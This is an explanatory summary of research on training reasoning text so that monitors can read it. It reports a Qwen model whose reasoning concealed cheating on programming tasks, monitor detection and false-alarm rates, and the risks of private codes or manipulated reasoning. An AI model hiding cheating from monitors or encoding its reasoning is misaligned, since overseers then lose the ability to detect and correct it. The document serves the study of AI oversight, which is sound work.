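Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training the reasoning text directly can improve it if the reward is suitable. They reward reasoning for carrying information about the output that follows, not for looking good or satisfying a monitor.

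The method uses the groups of outputs that GRPO already samples. For each output, the program computes the probability of that output given the reasoning that led to it, then the average of its probabilities given each chain of reasoning in the group. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, adjusted for the length of the output.

Suppose a group has two chains, and the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after both chains, the reward is zero, because an observer could predict the output equally well from either. The reward doesn't require labels for bad behaviour, which is useful when developers don't yet know what they will want to detect.

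A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, the method penalizes changes in the outputs that follow from a given chain, so a sentence should still lead to the same kind of output as it did before training. It also gives no extra reward to chains that are already among the most informative, so that training concentrates on the others.

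In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first damaged the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, by training it to answer correctly with fewer tokens. Another language model rated how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, the average rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480 in 200 training steps. The drop is fairly small, but it is evidence that pressure to be brief harms monitorability, even if the scorer used in training ignores what the reasoning contains.

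The table shows how much of the loss the new training recovered, and how much of the reduction in length it preserved.

| Test | Monitorability loss recovered | Token savings preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The model trained only on GPQA questions, so the improvements on the other two tests show some transfer. Recovery was weakest on AIME, which requires the longest derivations of the three. The recovered text need not be much longer, which suggests the compression had removed useful information as well as padding.

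A harder case was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose reasoning no longer revealed when it had cheated on programming tasks. A monitor detected only 1.4% of its cheating, with false alarms on 2.9% of its other answers. After the new training, the monitor detected 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9%. The model also solved more tasks properly than the versions trained without the penalty on changed outputs. When the training rewarded longer reasoning instead, detection rose to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

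Without the penalty, the monitor detected 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other answers. By Guan and colleagues' product of rates, this version would score higher, at about 0.44 against 0.36. A developer who has to investigate every alarm might well prefer the version with the lower score. With either version, the monitor missed a large part of the cheating.

The method also improved models that nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors and probes (small classifiers that read a model's hidden vectors) both predicted unsafe behaviour better on three benchmarks. A score can rise either because the model reveals a strategy it already used or because it switches to different behaviour that is easier to explain. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second may be just as good for safety.

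Because the method trains the reasoning text, it could teach a model to manipulate that text. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in controllability on GPQA after adjusting for length. This result is reassuring about one known risk, but it comes from one kind of test on one set of questions.

Other researchers reward monitorability more directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge during reinforcement learning and three different models as monitors in the evaluation. Separate monitors are needed because the trained model could learn to satisfy its judge without becoming easier for anyone else to read. One monitor is also a Qwen model and may share some of the judge's preferences, so the Llama and OpenAI monitors provide the stricter test.
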